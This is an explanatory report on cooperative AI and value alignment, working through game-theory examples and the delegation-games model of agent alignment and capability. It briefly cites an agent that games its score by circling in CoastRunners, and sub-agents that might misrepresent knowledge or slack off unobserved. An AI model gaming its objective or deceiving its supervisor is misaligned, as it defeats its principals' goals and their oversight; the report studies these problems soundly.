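# How Cooperative AI Relates to Value Alignment

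## What cooperative AI and value alignment each try to achieve

Value alignment means that an AI system's aims match what some person or group values. Researchers also use the phrase for the work of building such systems. Cooperative AI is a younger field that studies how people and machines with partly different interests can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Both deal with AI systems that act on someone's behalf, and both borrow from economics and game theory. Alignment researchers ask what aims a machine should have, while cooperation researchers usually take each party's aims as given and ask how the parties can avoid undermining one another's aims.

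An AI system's principal is the person or group it acts for. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. Economists have long studied how a principal can get the right actions from an agent who has their own goals. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that AI changes the problem, because whoever builds the agent also has to supply its goals.

### What alignment aims at

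*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides that task into a technical side and a normative side. The technical side is building a machine that reliably acts on a chosen value or principle. This is harder than it sounds. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score went round in circles, scoring highly, and never finished the race. The normative side is deciding which values to put in, and Gabriel distinguishes six candidates.

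The possible targets of alignment call for different actions even in trivial cases. Suppose a man who has smoked for twenty years tells his assistant program to add cigarettes to the weekly shop. A program aligned with his *instructions* adds cigarettes of any brand, in any number. One aligned with his *expressed intentions* adds two packets of his usual brand, since that is what he meant. One aligned with his *revealed preferences* might order them before he asks, because he has bought them every week for years. One aligned with his *informed preferences*, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts, might suggest nicotine patches. One aligned with his *interests* leaves the cigarettes out, whatever he would want. One aligned with *values* does what it morally ought to do, as he or his society understands that, which could include respecting his right to run his own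 life and protecting the health of the daughter who shares his flat. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these targets.

Technical work now commonly uses a much narrower notion, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). In this sense, an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Suppose an assistant buys apples for its principal because it believes she likes them, when she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Teaching it that she prefers oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called this property "intent alignment", and the name is still used.

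Intent alignment is weaker than value alignment in two ways. It puts no limit on what the principal may want, so an assistant that tries to help a burglar is intent-aligned with the burglar. It also leaves open why the assistant tries. A decorator might paint a client's hall the colour he wants because he is paying her, while his sister might do it because she wants him to like his hall. Both are trying to do what he wants, but only the sister would carry on if he ran out of money. A machine could be intent-aligned in the way the decorator is, as one party to a bargain, and this is one case where alignment and cooperation are hard to separate.

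The definition has weaknesses, some of which Christiano acknowledges. It is unclear what it means for a machine to "try" to do something. The objective that a system's training optimised may not be what the system is trying to achieve. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be odd to say that humans are trying to maximise it. There is also no sharp line between a system that is badly wrong about what its principal wants and one that is pursuing something else, and at some point the two behave alike.

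Usage elsewhere is even looser. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, a long survey of the field, define the goal as behaviour in line with human intentions and values, and emphasise a system's objectives more than its capabilities. Yet under one of the conceptions catalogued in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a system is aligned when it reliably executes the tasks its users give it, which is close to equating alignment with competence. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. That seems right as a description of the literature, but it does no great harm here as long as we distinguish a system's aims from its competence.

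### What cooperative AI takes as given

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out the research agenda for cooperative AI in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They define the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, "humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They also insist on a precise scope because they worry that the term would otherwise expand to cover related fields, including "aligned AI".

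Cooperative AI keeps its scope precise by taking the parties' basic preferences as given. Suppose one company uses software to buy timber and another uses software to sell it. A researcher in cooperative AI can ask whether the two programs will agree on a price and a delivery date that suit both companies, and what might stop them. Whether the buyer ought to want the timber is outside the field's scope. This lets researchers tell whether joint welfare went up without first settling any ethical questions. However, the calculation leaves out the forest, and anyone else outside the deal, unless the researcher includes them.

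Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a problem of "vertical" coordination between a human principal and a machine agent. The human's preferences have priority, so if the machine's differ, the machine should change. Cooperative AI, in their account, is chiefly about "horizontal" coordination among two or more principals whose preferences all count. If two people each send an AI assistant to haggle over a flat, each person is vertically related to their own assistant and horizontally related to the other person.

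When the human has priority over the agent, the natural ways to resolve a disagreement are to change the agent's preferences or, failing that, to control the agent so that the human's preferences prevail anyway. Neither remedy is available between equals. The buyer of the flat may not rewrite the seller's preferences, so she has to bargain, and for that she needs ways to make herself believed and to tell whether the seller will keep his word. Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research has neglected these problems, though they see alignment and cooperative AI as complementary.

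They say that when alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have *pure common interest*, which is an edge case among cooperation problems. If the assistant wants just what its principal wants, any outcome that is better for her is also better by its own standards, and neither gains by cheating the other. The two can still fail through what *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls "miscoordination", meaning failures between agents who share a goal, such as two rescuers who search the same half of the wood. But bluffing and broken promises, which are most of what makes cooperation hard, no longer arise.

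Later descriptions of the field have blurred this boundary somewhat. *What is Cooperative AI?*, the opening unit of a course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in the area, describes the aim as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. In an introductory post called *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff describes cooperative intelligence as an ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and says they had wondered whether this was just alignment under another name. The post answers that the difference shows up in social dilemmas. Judging that answer requires a little game theory.

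### Interests that agree, conflict, or do both

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever is better for one player is better for all. Two drivers choosing which side of an otherwise empty road to use are nearly in this position, since each wants only to match the other. In a game of pure conflict, such as chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive games. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want a sale but disagree about the price.

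Pure conflict is uncommon. If two players have two options each, and we record only how each player ranks the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority leave the players some common interest. With a third player, two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the other one. AI researchers have nonetheless given pure conflict a lot of attention. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations to work on multi-agent problems and found that around 10 to 15 per cent of those in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics.

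The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, two delivery firms, Northway and Southgate, share a loading bay and leave their schedules to AI dispatchers. Each morning, each dispatcher can keep to the agreed hours (cooperate) or send its vans early and hog the bay (defect). The table gives each firm's daily profit in hundreds of pounds, with Northway's first.

| | Southgate cooperates | Southgate defects |
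|---|---|---|
| **Northway cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Northway defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Southgate keeps to its hours, Northway makes 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Southgate defects, Northway makes 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So defecting pays Northway better whatever Southgate does. The same reasoning holds for Southgate, so both dispatchers defect, and each firm makes 1 that day instead of the 3 it would have made if both had cooperated.

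Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. If Northway alone went back to its proper hours, its profit would fall from 1 to 0. No other cell of the table is an equilibrium. From mutual cooperation, either firm can raise its profit from 3 to 5 by defecting, and where only one firm cooperates, that firm can raise its profit from 0 to 1 by defecting too. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and here both firms would earn 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

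An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation is better for both firms. The other three outcomes are, including the two lopsided ones. When Northway makes 5 and Southgate makes 0, for example, every alternative lowers Northway's profit. Pareto-optimality is therefore a weak test that an unfair outcome can pass. Mutual cooperation also has the highest total profit, at 6 against 5, 5 and 2, but judging outcomes by adding profits across firms is a further assumption.

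A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The exact payoffs don't matter in a single round. Dafoe and colleagues use 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5 where the table has 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the equilibrium is the same because the payoffs are in the same order.

There are ways to achieve joint gains while taking the firms' preferences as given. If Southgate's dispatcher can provably bind itself to cooperate if and only if Northway does, Northway can no longer make 5 and must choose between 3 and 1. Repetition can also sustain cooperation. Suppose each firm values tomorrow's profit at a fraction *d* of today's, there is no known last day, and each dispatcher responds to a first breach by defecting forever. Keeping to the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), while breaking it today is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).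 Keeping to it is worth at least as much when *d* is ½ or more, so the firms can sustain cooperation if they value tomorrow's profit at least half as much as today's.

On the single day when both dispatchers defected, each was trying to make as much money as it could for its own firm, as its firm wanted. Both were aligned by Christiano's definition, yet both firms did badly. The post's answer therefore holds up, because aligning each dispatcher more closely with its own firm would not remove this failure.

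The loose usage does cause trouble here, because it could suggest that a dispatcher whose behaviour leaves its firm poorer was never aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes two senses of misalignment, departure from a specified target and harmful outcomes, and recommends assessing alignment against a target fixed in advance. This suits our purposes because if every bad joint outcome counted as misalignment, aligned systems would cooperate by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

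### Being able to cooperate and being inclined to

The dispatchers could fail because they are unable to reach and keep an agreement, or because they are able to but not inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. *Cooperative capability* is the ability to find, agree on and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements. *Cooperative disposition* is a system's tendency to act for joint benefit, including when it would gain more by defecting.

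A dispatcher might accurately predict its rival's timetable, propose a better one, and keep to it for eleven months, then seize the bay in the week before Christmas, when the bay is worth most. It is fully capable of cooperating but not disposed to. A second dispatcher might always keep to its hours but lack the capability to cooperate well. Against a rival that always defects, it earns 0 while the rival earns 5, and it never works out that it could threaten to retaliate or ask for new terms. The foundation warns against treating this second kind of agent as the goal, arguing that few people would deploy something so easy to exploit.

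Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind one is looking at. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli adds that a system may cooperate in an experiment only because it lacks the strategic skill to notice that defecting would benefit it. It might then stop cooperating as that skill improved.

Of the two, disposition is much closer to alignment. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives as examples of cooperative dispositions that an agent helps strangers, reciprocates help, and takes an intrinsic interest in others achieving their goals. The last of these is already a value. It also fits awkwardly with a field that takes preferences as given, because caring about the other side changes the agent's payoffs and therefore the game. Suppose each dispatcher adds the rival firm's profit, weighted by *w*, to its own firm's. Against a cooperator,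 cooperating is now worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is still worth 5, so cooperating is better once *w* exceeds ⅔. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better once *w* exceeds ¼. Two dispatchers with *w* above ⅔ will always cooperate, and their firms will make 3 each. But either of them would give up the bay every day to a rival that cared only about its own firm's profit. Since the dispatcher's firm also wanted only profit, on the narrow reading of alignment the disposition that produced cooperation has made the agent *less* aligned with its own principal.

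### Learning what others want

So far we have assumed that all agents know what the others want, but real agents have to find out. Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from their actions, words, or feedback. Alignment researchers pursue it because nobody can write down a complete list of what people care about, and a machine that works from an incomplete list may do damage.

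Dafoe and colleagues treat the same skill as part of cooperation and illustrate it with a game in which nobody is tempted to cheat. Two researchers each choose between problem C and problem D. The first prefers C whether or not the other joins her, though she would like company. The second is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If he knows her preferences, he picks C and both score 1. If he does not, he may guess D and end up working alone, which gives him 0 and her 0.5. Their scores fall only because he did not know what she wanted. A machine assistant with a new principal is in much the same position as the second researcher, and AI researchers have built formal models on this idea, called assistance games.

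Three questions remain. The first is whether a system that is skilled at cooperating will also be aligned, since it might be excellent at finding and keeping bargains while caring nothing for the people it bargains with. The second is whether aligned systems will cooperate. Hammond and colleagues hold that aligning agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if the actors' own interests diverge. The third is whether value learning is itself a form of cooperation, in which a person helps the machine find out what she wants.

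## A formal model that separates alignment from cooperation

To find out whether skill at cooperating makes an AI system aligned, we need to measure the two separately. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes a way to do this. In a delegation game, several principals each hand a task to an AI agent. The agents then play a game among themselves, and the principals bear the results. The two delivery firms and their dispatchers were in a delegation game that was easy to analyse, because each dispatcher's goals exactly matched its firm's.

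Sourbut and colleagues call it a problem of control when an agent fails to act as its own principal would like, and a problem of cooperation when the agents do badly together. Either problem may come from what the agents want (alignment) or from how good they are at getting it (capability). Sourbut and colleagues score each of these four kinds of failure from 0 to 1.

### Two cars and two passengers

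Their example has two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger, here called Ada and Ben. Each car can take route A, the autobahn, or route B, the road along the beachfront. A car gets a payoff of 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, they slow each other down, which lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers have their own payoffs, which may differ from those of their cars.

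| Ada's car | Ben's car | Payoffs to the cars | Cars' average | Payoffs to Ada and Ben | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

A delegation game has one set of strategies and two sets of payoffs. The strategies form the agents' game when paired with the cars' payoffs, and the principals' game when paired with the passengers' payoffs. Only the agents choose strategies. Sourbut and colleagues judge an outcome by its *welfare*, the average payoff, and ultimately care about the principals' welfare.

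Considering the cars alone, if Ben's car takes the autobahn, Ada's car gets 3 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront. If Ben's car takes the beachfront, Ada's car gets 6 from the autobahn and 0 from the beachfront. The autobahn is better for Ada's car either way, and the same is true for Ben's car. Both therefore take the autobahn, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and they average 3.

The cars could average 4 if one of them took the beachfront. That car would drop from 3 to 2, so it has no reason to do this on a single trip without getting something in return. But if the cars took turns, each would average 4 over time. The *ideal* average is 6, which they would get if each could have its favourite outcome at the same time. They can't, because each car's favourite is to have the autobahn to itself.

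### The four measures

*Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match those of its principal. Comparing raw payoffs would be misleading, because the same preferences can appear as different numbers: multiply all of Ada's payoffs by ten, or add five to each, and she still wants the same things. So Sourbut and colleagues first rescale each list of payoffs, subtracting a constant to centre it and dividing by its size. They then measure the distance between the two rescaled lists:

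IA = 1 − ½ × (distance between the principal's and the agent's rescaled payoffs)

A score of 1 means identical preferences and a score of 0 means exactly opposite ones. In the paper's worked version of the two-car game, the distance is the largest gap on any single outcome. After rescaling, Ada's payoffs, in table order, are −1, 0, 1, 0, and her car's are 0, 1, −⅓, −1. The largest gap is 4/3, on the outcome where she has the beachfront and Ben has the autobahn, which is Ada's favourite outcome but only her car's third choice. Her car therefore scores 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. Ben's car differs from Ben by at most ⅓ and scores 5/6.

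(Using the largest gap keeps the arithmetic short, but it can give a score of 0 to preferences that are not exactly opposite. For the definition to work as intended, the distance has to rule this out. Ordinary straight-line distance does.)

*Individual capability* measures how well an agent pursues its own payoffs, whatever they are. Hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, and find the best and worst the agent could then get:

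IC = (what it gets − the worst it could get) / (the best it could get − the worst it could get)

When Ben's car takes the autobahn, Ada's car gets 3 if it also takes the autobahn and 2 if it takes the beachfront. If it always takes the autobahn, it scores 1. If it mistakenly takes the beachfront one time in ten, it gets 2.9 on average and scores 0.9.

*Collective alignment* measures how closely the agents' preferences match one another. Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with an imaginary agent who cares only about the group's average. An agent with larger payoffs counts for more:

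CA = 1 − (weighted average distance between each agent's rescaled payoffs and the group's)

For the two cars, the group's rescaled payoffs are 0, ⅓, ⅓, −1. Each car's payoffs are at a distance of ⅔ from the group's, so collective alignment is ⅓. The cars' interests partly align because both prefer not to be on the beachfront together, but they conflict because each prefers that the other give way.

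*Collective capability* measures how far the agents get beyond what self-interested play would give them. Let W be the best average they could attain, E the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and E′ the average in the worst near-equilibrium that agents of their actual individual capability might settle into. Collective capability is CC if the agents are sure to reach an average of at least:

E′ + CC × (W − E)

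For two fully rational cars, W is 4 and both E and E′ are 3. Cars that always crowd onto the autobahn score 0, and cars that always coordinate score 1. The definition covers only how much the agents gain by working together. It doesn't cover how bargaining breaks down or how the agents cooperate, which might be through promises, messages, norms or institutions.

When Ben's car gives way, it gets 2 when it could have had 3, so on that trip it appears to have no individual capability. The two capability scores are consistent only if individual capability describes what agents do when each looks after itself, and collective capability describes what they do together. Sourbut and colleagues treat the scores this way when they estimate them from data.

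The cars' average welfare is 3 instead of 4 because they lack collective capability. The remaining gap, from 4 to 6, is due to imperfect collective alignment, and even perfect coordination would not close it.

The passengers' losses have a different source, which is that Ada's car does not account for her preference for the sea. The passengers average 2.5 when both cars take the autobahn, but they could average 5 with Ada on the beachfront and Ben on the autobahn. Better coordination between the cars might produce that outcome. But it could just as easily send Ada down the autobahn and Ben along the beach, for an average of 3, because the cars' objectives rate both outcomes equally.

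### When better cooperation makes the passengers worse off

In the original example, the passengers gain at least something when the cars coordinate, but that depends on what the passengers want. In a variant invented for this report, the cars are as before, but Ada and Ben are moving house with their belongings split between the two cars, and they want to arrive together. If both cars take the autobahn, each passenger gets 6. If both take the beachfront, each gets 4. If the cars separate, whoever is on the autobahn gets 2 and has to wait for the other, who gets 0.

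Cars with no collective capability both take the autobahn, and Ada and Ben get their best possible outcome. Cars with perfect collective capability split up, and the passengers' average falls from 6 to 1. Better cooperation between the cars leaves the passengers worse off because the cars aim to avoid congestion, a goal the passengers don't share.

Both cars have an individual alignment of ⅓ in this variant. Ada's car had the same score in the original, where coordination could only help her. So we can infer from a middling alignment score that something may go wrong, but not whether more cooperation between the agents will help or hurt.

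Sourbut and colleagues prove that any delegation game can be modified to give any one of the four measures any value from 0 to 1 without changing the other three. (The individual measures have one score per agent, and these can be set separately.) The proof uses a different modification for each kind of measure. Capability depends on how the agents play, so one can change it without changing any payoffs. To change individual alignment, one can alter the principals' payoffs and keep the agents' the same. To change collective alignment, one can alter the agents' payoffs and then adjust the principals' so that each principal's payoffs are as far from its agent's as before.

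A high score for cooperation therefore does not logically guarantee a high score for alignment, or the reverse. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately designed the measures to vary independently, so the result shows that cooperation and alignment can differ in principle. Whether they do differ in AI systems that people actually train is an empirical question. The training that makes a system a good negotiator might also tend to make it care about its principal, or it might do the opposite.

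### How much the principals can lose

Sourbut and colleagues show that good control can't in general make up for poor cooperation. They construct a prisoner's dilemma in which every agent wants exactly what its principal wants and plays perfectly rationally, yet almost all the available welfare is lost. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.99 and mutual defection pays 0.01, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Both defect, as the dispatchers did, and end up with 0.01 each instead of 0.99, a loss of 98 per cent of the distance between the best and worst payoffs. The equivalent loss in the loading-bay game was 40 per cent. Moving the payoff for mutual cooperation closer to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection closer to 0 brings the loss as near to 100 per cent as one likes.

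Making the agents' preferences more similar need not help either. Sourbut and colleagues show this with the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers each claim compensation for a lost suitcase, and the airline pays both of them the lower claim, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Each does best by slightly undercutting the other, and if both reason this way, they end up claiming the minimum. As the range of possible claims grows and the bonus stays small, the travellers' interests become almost identical, since both want the lower claim to be high. Collective alignment then approaches 1, but so does the share of welfare they lose.

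Small mistakes can also do a lot of damage. For any error rate above zero, there is a game whose only equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but where agents can end up with close to the worst possible average payoff even if each misses out on only that fraction of what it could get. This can happen because individual capability is based on how an agent's payoff compares with the most it could get *given what the others are doing*. If the others are doing something disastrous, an agent can respond almost perfectly and still get very little.

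The main theorem puts a limit on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their best attainable average and the average they actually get. With *n* principals:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(E − E′) + (1 − CC)(W − E)] + R

The sum on the left covers failures of individual alignment. Each principal's misalignment counts in proportion to sᵢ, the size of their payoffs after centring, so a misaligned agent does more damage when its principal has more at stake. The constant K depends on how one measures distance and equals 1 for the largest-gap method.

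The terms in square brackets measure losses from the agents' own failures. E − E′ is what they lose through individual mistakes, and (1 − CC)(W − E) is what they lose by failing to work together. The factor r converts these losses from the agents' scale to the principals' scale, since a unit of payoff to Ben's car might correspond to a large or a small benefit for Ben. Each principal-agent pair has its own conversion rate, the size of the principal's payoffs divided by the size of the agent's, and r can be any number between the lowest and the highest of these rates.

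The remainder R corrects for using a single rate for everyone. It is zero if all the pairs have the same rate, or if the agents have identical preferences and r is chosen suitably.

In the original two-car game with both cars on the autobahn, the centred payoffs have size 1 for Ada, 3 for Ben and 3 for each car. The alignment term is 2 × (1 × ⅔ + 3 × ⅙), or about 2.33. The conversion rates are ⅓ for Ada and 1 for Ben (the paper's appendix swaps them by mistake). If we take r as 1, the agents' failures contribute 1 and the remainder is ⅓. So the limit is about 3.67, and the passengers' actual loss is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

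The limit is therefore correct but not tight, and it can be much looser. In the house-moving variant with well-coordinated cars, the alignment term alone is 8, although the passengers lose only 5, the most they could lose in any outcome. The theorem is more useful for its structure than for its numbers. It includes a term for every source of loss, so if every term is zero, there is no loss.

Collective alignment (CA) also bounds the gap between the ideal average and the best attainable one. The gap is at most K times the average size of the agents' payoffs times (1 − CA). For the cars, this bound is 1 × 3 × ⅔ = 2, exactly the gap between the ideal 6 and the attainable 4.

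### Simulations, and the difficulty of measuring capability

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure from 0 to 1 while holding the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes that agents with those scores could reach, and averaged the principals' welfare across them.

The principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Low collective alignment also capped what the principals could get, even when the other measures were high. The overall pattern held in further runs with up to about 1,000 outcomes per game and the other measures fixed at values between 0 and 1, though the theoretical limits were looser in the larger games.

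I would not rely on the finding that alignment matters more. No AI system learned or negotiated anything in these simulations. The program drew payoffs at random and selected the outcomes that fitted the chosen scores, so it was mainly checking the algebra. Two real assistants arranging a merger would face far more than ten outcomes, and finding a good one might then be the main difficulty.

In practice, we would have to estimate the scores from what agents do. Of the two, alignment is much easier to estimate. If we observe a sample of outcomes and the payoffs each principal and agent got from them, we can compare the principals' payoffs with the agents' directly. A larger sample gives a better estimate, and it doesn't matter how the agents produced those outcomes.

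Measuring capability requires comparing the agents' results with outcomes that may never have occurred. Suppose we watch the two cars for a year and both take the autobahn every day. We can't tell from this record whether they are bad at coordinating or whether 3 is the most any pair of cars could get. We also can't tell how agents would do alone if we have only seen them act together.

Sourbut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no payoff is negative and that we observe the agents both alone and together. The lowest average the agents reach together, divided by the highest, is then an upper limit on their collective capability. This limit can be far above the true score. For example, if the cars' true score is 0 and we observe averages of 3 and 4, the limit is ¾. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment estimates were far more accurate than capability estimates.

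But alignment looks easy here partly because the model assumes we can see the agents' payoffs. With a real AI system, working out its goals is a large part of the alignment problem. A record of the cars' routes would not show how much weight Ada's car gives to congestion, so we could not compare its preferences with Ada's.

### Are the four measures necessary and sufficient?

Sourbut and colleagues conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. This conclusion is right only with some qualifications.

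If every agent is perfectly rational, cooperates perfectly with the others, and wants exactly what its principal wants, that is enough for the agents to reach their own highest average. For the principals, Sourbut and colleagues can prove only that the outcome is Pareto-optimal, and very lopsided outcomes can be Pareto-optimal, as with the loading bay.

Another invented case shows how this happens. Suppose Ada and Ben rank the outcomes exactly as their cars do, but Ben is rushing to catch a flight and has three times as much at stake. His payoffs are three times his car's, while Ada's are the same as her car's. Tripling Ben's payoffs doesn't change his preferences, so individual alignment is perfect. The cars also coordinate perfectly, and their average payoff is the same whichever of them gets the autobahn. If Ben gets it, he has 18 and Ada has 2, an average of 10. If Ada gets it, they have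 6 each, an average of 6. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so the cars may well choose the one that is worse by 4. In the theorem, this whole loss appears in the remainder R.

The missing condition is that the agents must give each principal the same relative weight as the welfare standard does. In simulations where the conversion rates were unequal, Sourbut and colleagues found that principals could lose welfare even when the agents were perfectly aligned and lost nothing by their own lights. It is not obvious where an AI agent's weights would come from. They might reflect instructions, or the rates at which the agents can exchange one good for another, and neither source need be fair. (In this example, one might also doubt that the 18–2 split is really the better outcome. How to weigh different people is a further question.)

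Perfect scores are enough without the extra condition only if collective alignment is also perfect. The remainder then disappears, and the principals get their highest average. But in that case all the agents want the same thing and all the principals do too, so no interests conflict.

High scores on these measures are also not always necessary for a good outcome, because principals can get one by luck. In the house-moving variant, the cars were misaligned and had no collective capability, but the passengers still got the best outcome available. Differences in preferences can also be harmless, as in the original example, where Ada and Ben have a collective alignment of ⅝ by the largest-gap method but share a favourite outcome. High scores are necessary only to guarantee good outcomes in every possible game.

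### What the model leaves out

Each principal in a delegation game has exactly one agent, and only the agents act. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that later work could relax both assumptions. They also treat everyone's preferences as fixed, so the model can't represent Ada coming to like the autobahn because her car keeps taking it. Work from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to several of these limits, though mostly in models built for other purposes.

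Real principals can at least choose what to tell their agents. In the preprint *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) examines when they do best by telling the truth. In one example, an advertiser values a slot at 200 and uses a program that bids whatever value she reports. Her one rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the rival's bid, she does best by reporting 200. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, reporting 200 earns her nothing because she pays 200 whenever she wins. If she instead reports 100, she wins a third of the time and gains 100 each time, or about 33 on average.

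Dube proves that the most a principal can gain by lying to her agent is the difference in value to her between the best action she could have steered it to take and the action it takes when told the truth. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when the agent is *loyal*, meaning that when told the truth, it already takes the best action she could have steered it to take. Loyalty here combines individual alignment with individual capability, since the bidding program failed the advertiser without having any aims of its own. The condition is weak in one respect, because an agent that ignores its instructions and always does the same thing satisfies it, as the principal gains nothing by lying to it.

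Loyal agents are not necessarily good for the group, either. Dube describes two principals whose agents can each hunt stag or hare. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 3. Given honest instructions, both agents hunt hare, and neither principal can gain by steering only her own agent differently. If both principals steer towards stag, the total rises from 6 to 8. A rule that removed the option of hunting stag would not make either principal worse off when each is considered separately, but it would keep the pair's total at 6.

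Delegating may also change how the principals behave. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they worked through an agent programmed in advance. One explanation is that they could not react in anger once the game had started. The review also cites evidence that delegation can make people more selfish and more willing to cheat. So it may be a mistake to infer a principal's payoffs from how she behaves when she acts for herself.

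Assuming one agent per principal leaves out a good deal of economics. With a single agent, a principal who wants to maximise total welfare can give the agent the whole value of the work, and the agent will put in the right amount of effort. *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) starts from the observation that this fails with several agents, because each is tempted to free-ride on the others' efforts. When several principals share one agent, the outcome depends on how much their interests differ, according to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026). If their interests are not too different, they can jointly cover the agent's costs, and each does at least as well as by controlling the agent alone. If their interests are nearly opposed, they bid against one another and one of them overpays for control. A family sharing a household assistant could be in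 either situation.

Agents may also delegate to other agents. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) models chains of AI delegates with a single principal at the top, and treats the distance between a delegate's objective and that principal's welfare as a cost. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervising AI that delegates subtasks. They emphasise what the supervisor can't see, such as what a sub-agent has read or the reasoning behind its answer. If the sub-agent's goals differ from the supervisor's, it may have reason to misrepresent what it knows or to slack off unobserved. Delegation games don't include this problem, because the payoffs are known from the start.

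Sourbut and colleagues also assume that everyone has already delegated decisions to an agent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask whether a principal who is unsure of an agent's values and beliefs should delegate to it at all. They consider only one principal and one agent. For the principal to be willing to let the agent make any decision whatsoever, the two must be almost perfectly aligned, meaning that she would adopt its ranking of the options if she learned what it believes and wants. The standard is much lower for particular kinds of decision. People reasonably let financial advisers invest for them because the advisers know more, even though the advisers want fees that the clients would rather not pay. Likewise, a noticeably misaligned AI agent could be worth using for a specific job if it knows more than its principal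 or has options that she lacks.

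## Why AI systems that serve their users can still fail one another

Delegation games put an upper limit on what principals can lose when their agents cooperate badly, but they do not describe how negotiations break down. Economists and political scientists have studied that question for decades, often to explain war. War puzzles them because both sides would usually have been better off agreeing in advance to the division of land or money they ended up with, without fighting.

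Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* asks why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might end up in costly conflicts. A conflict is costly if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. Building on James Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war, Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in costly conflicts only because of private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination. Some preferences also make conflict more likely by making it less unpleasant for the agents.

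### A bargain that both sides should accept

Suppose two countries, Norland and Merrow, claim the same fishing ground. It is worth 1 to each, and they can divide it in any proportion. Each country has handed the dispute to an AI agent whose goals exactly match its own. If they fight, the winner takes the whole ground, but each side loses 0.1 from the fighting itself. Both agents estimate Norland's chance of winning at 0.6.

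Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to Norland and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to Merrow. Norland gains from any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and Merrow gains if it keeps more than 0.3, so that Norland gets less than 0.7. Both countries therefore do better by settling than by fighting if Norland's share is between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from fighting.

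Now suppose Norland's agent believes Norland's chance of winning is 0.9, while Merrow's agent still puts that chance at 0.6. Norland's agent expects 0.8 from fighting, so it won't accept less. Merrow's agent will concede at most 0.7. No division satisfies both, so they fight. If Merrow's estimate was correct, Norland gets 0.5 on average and Merrow gets 0.3, so the fight wastes 0.2 in total even though both agents were loyal to their own sides.

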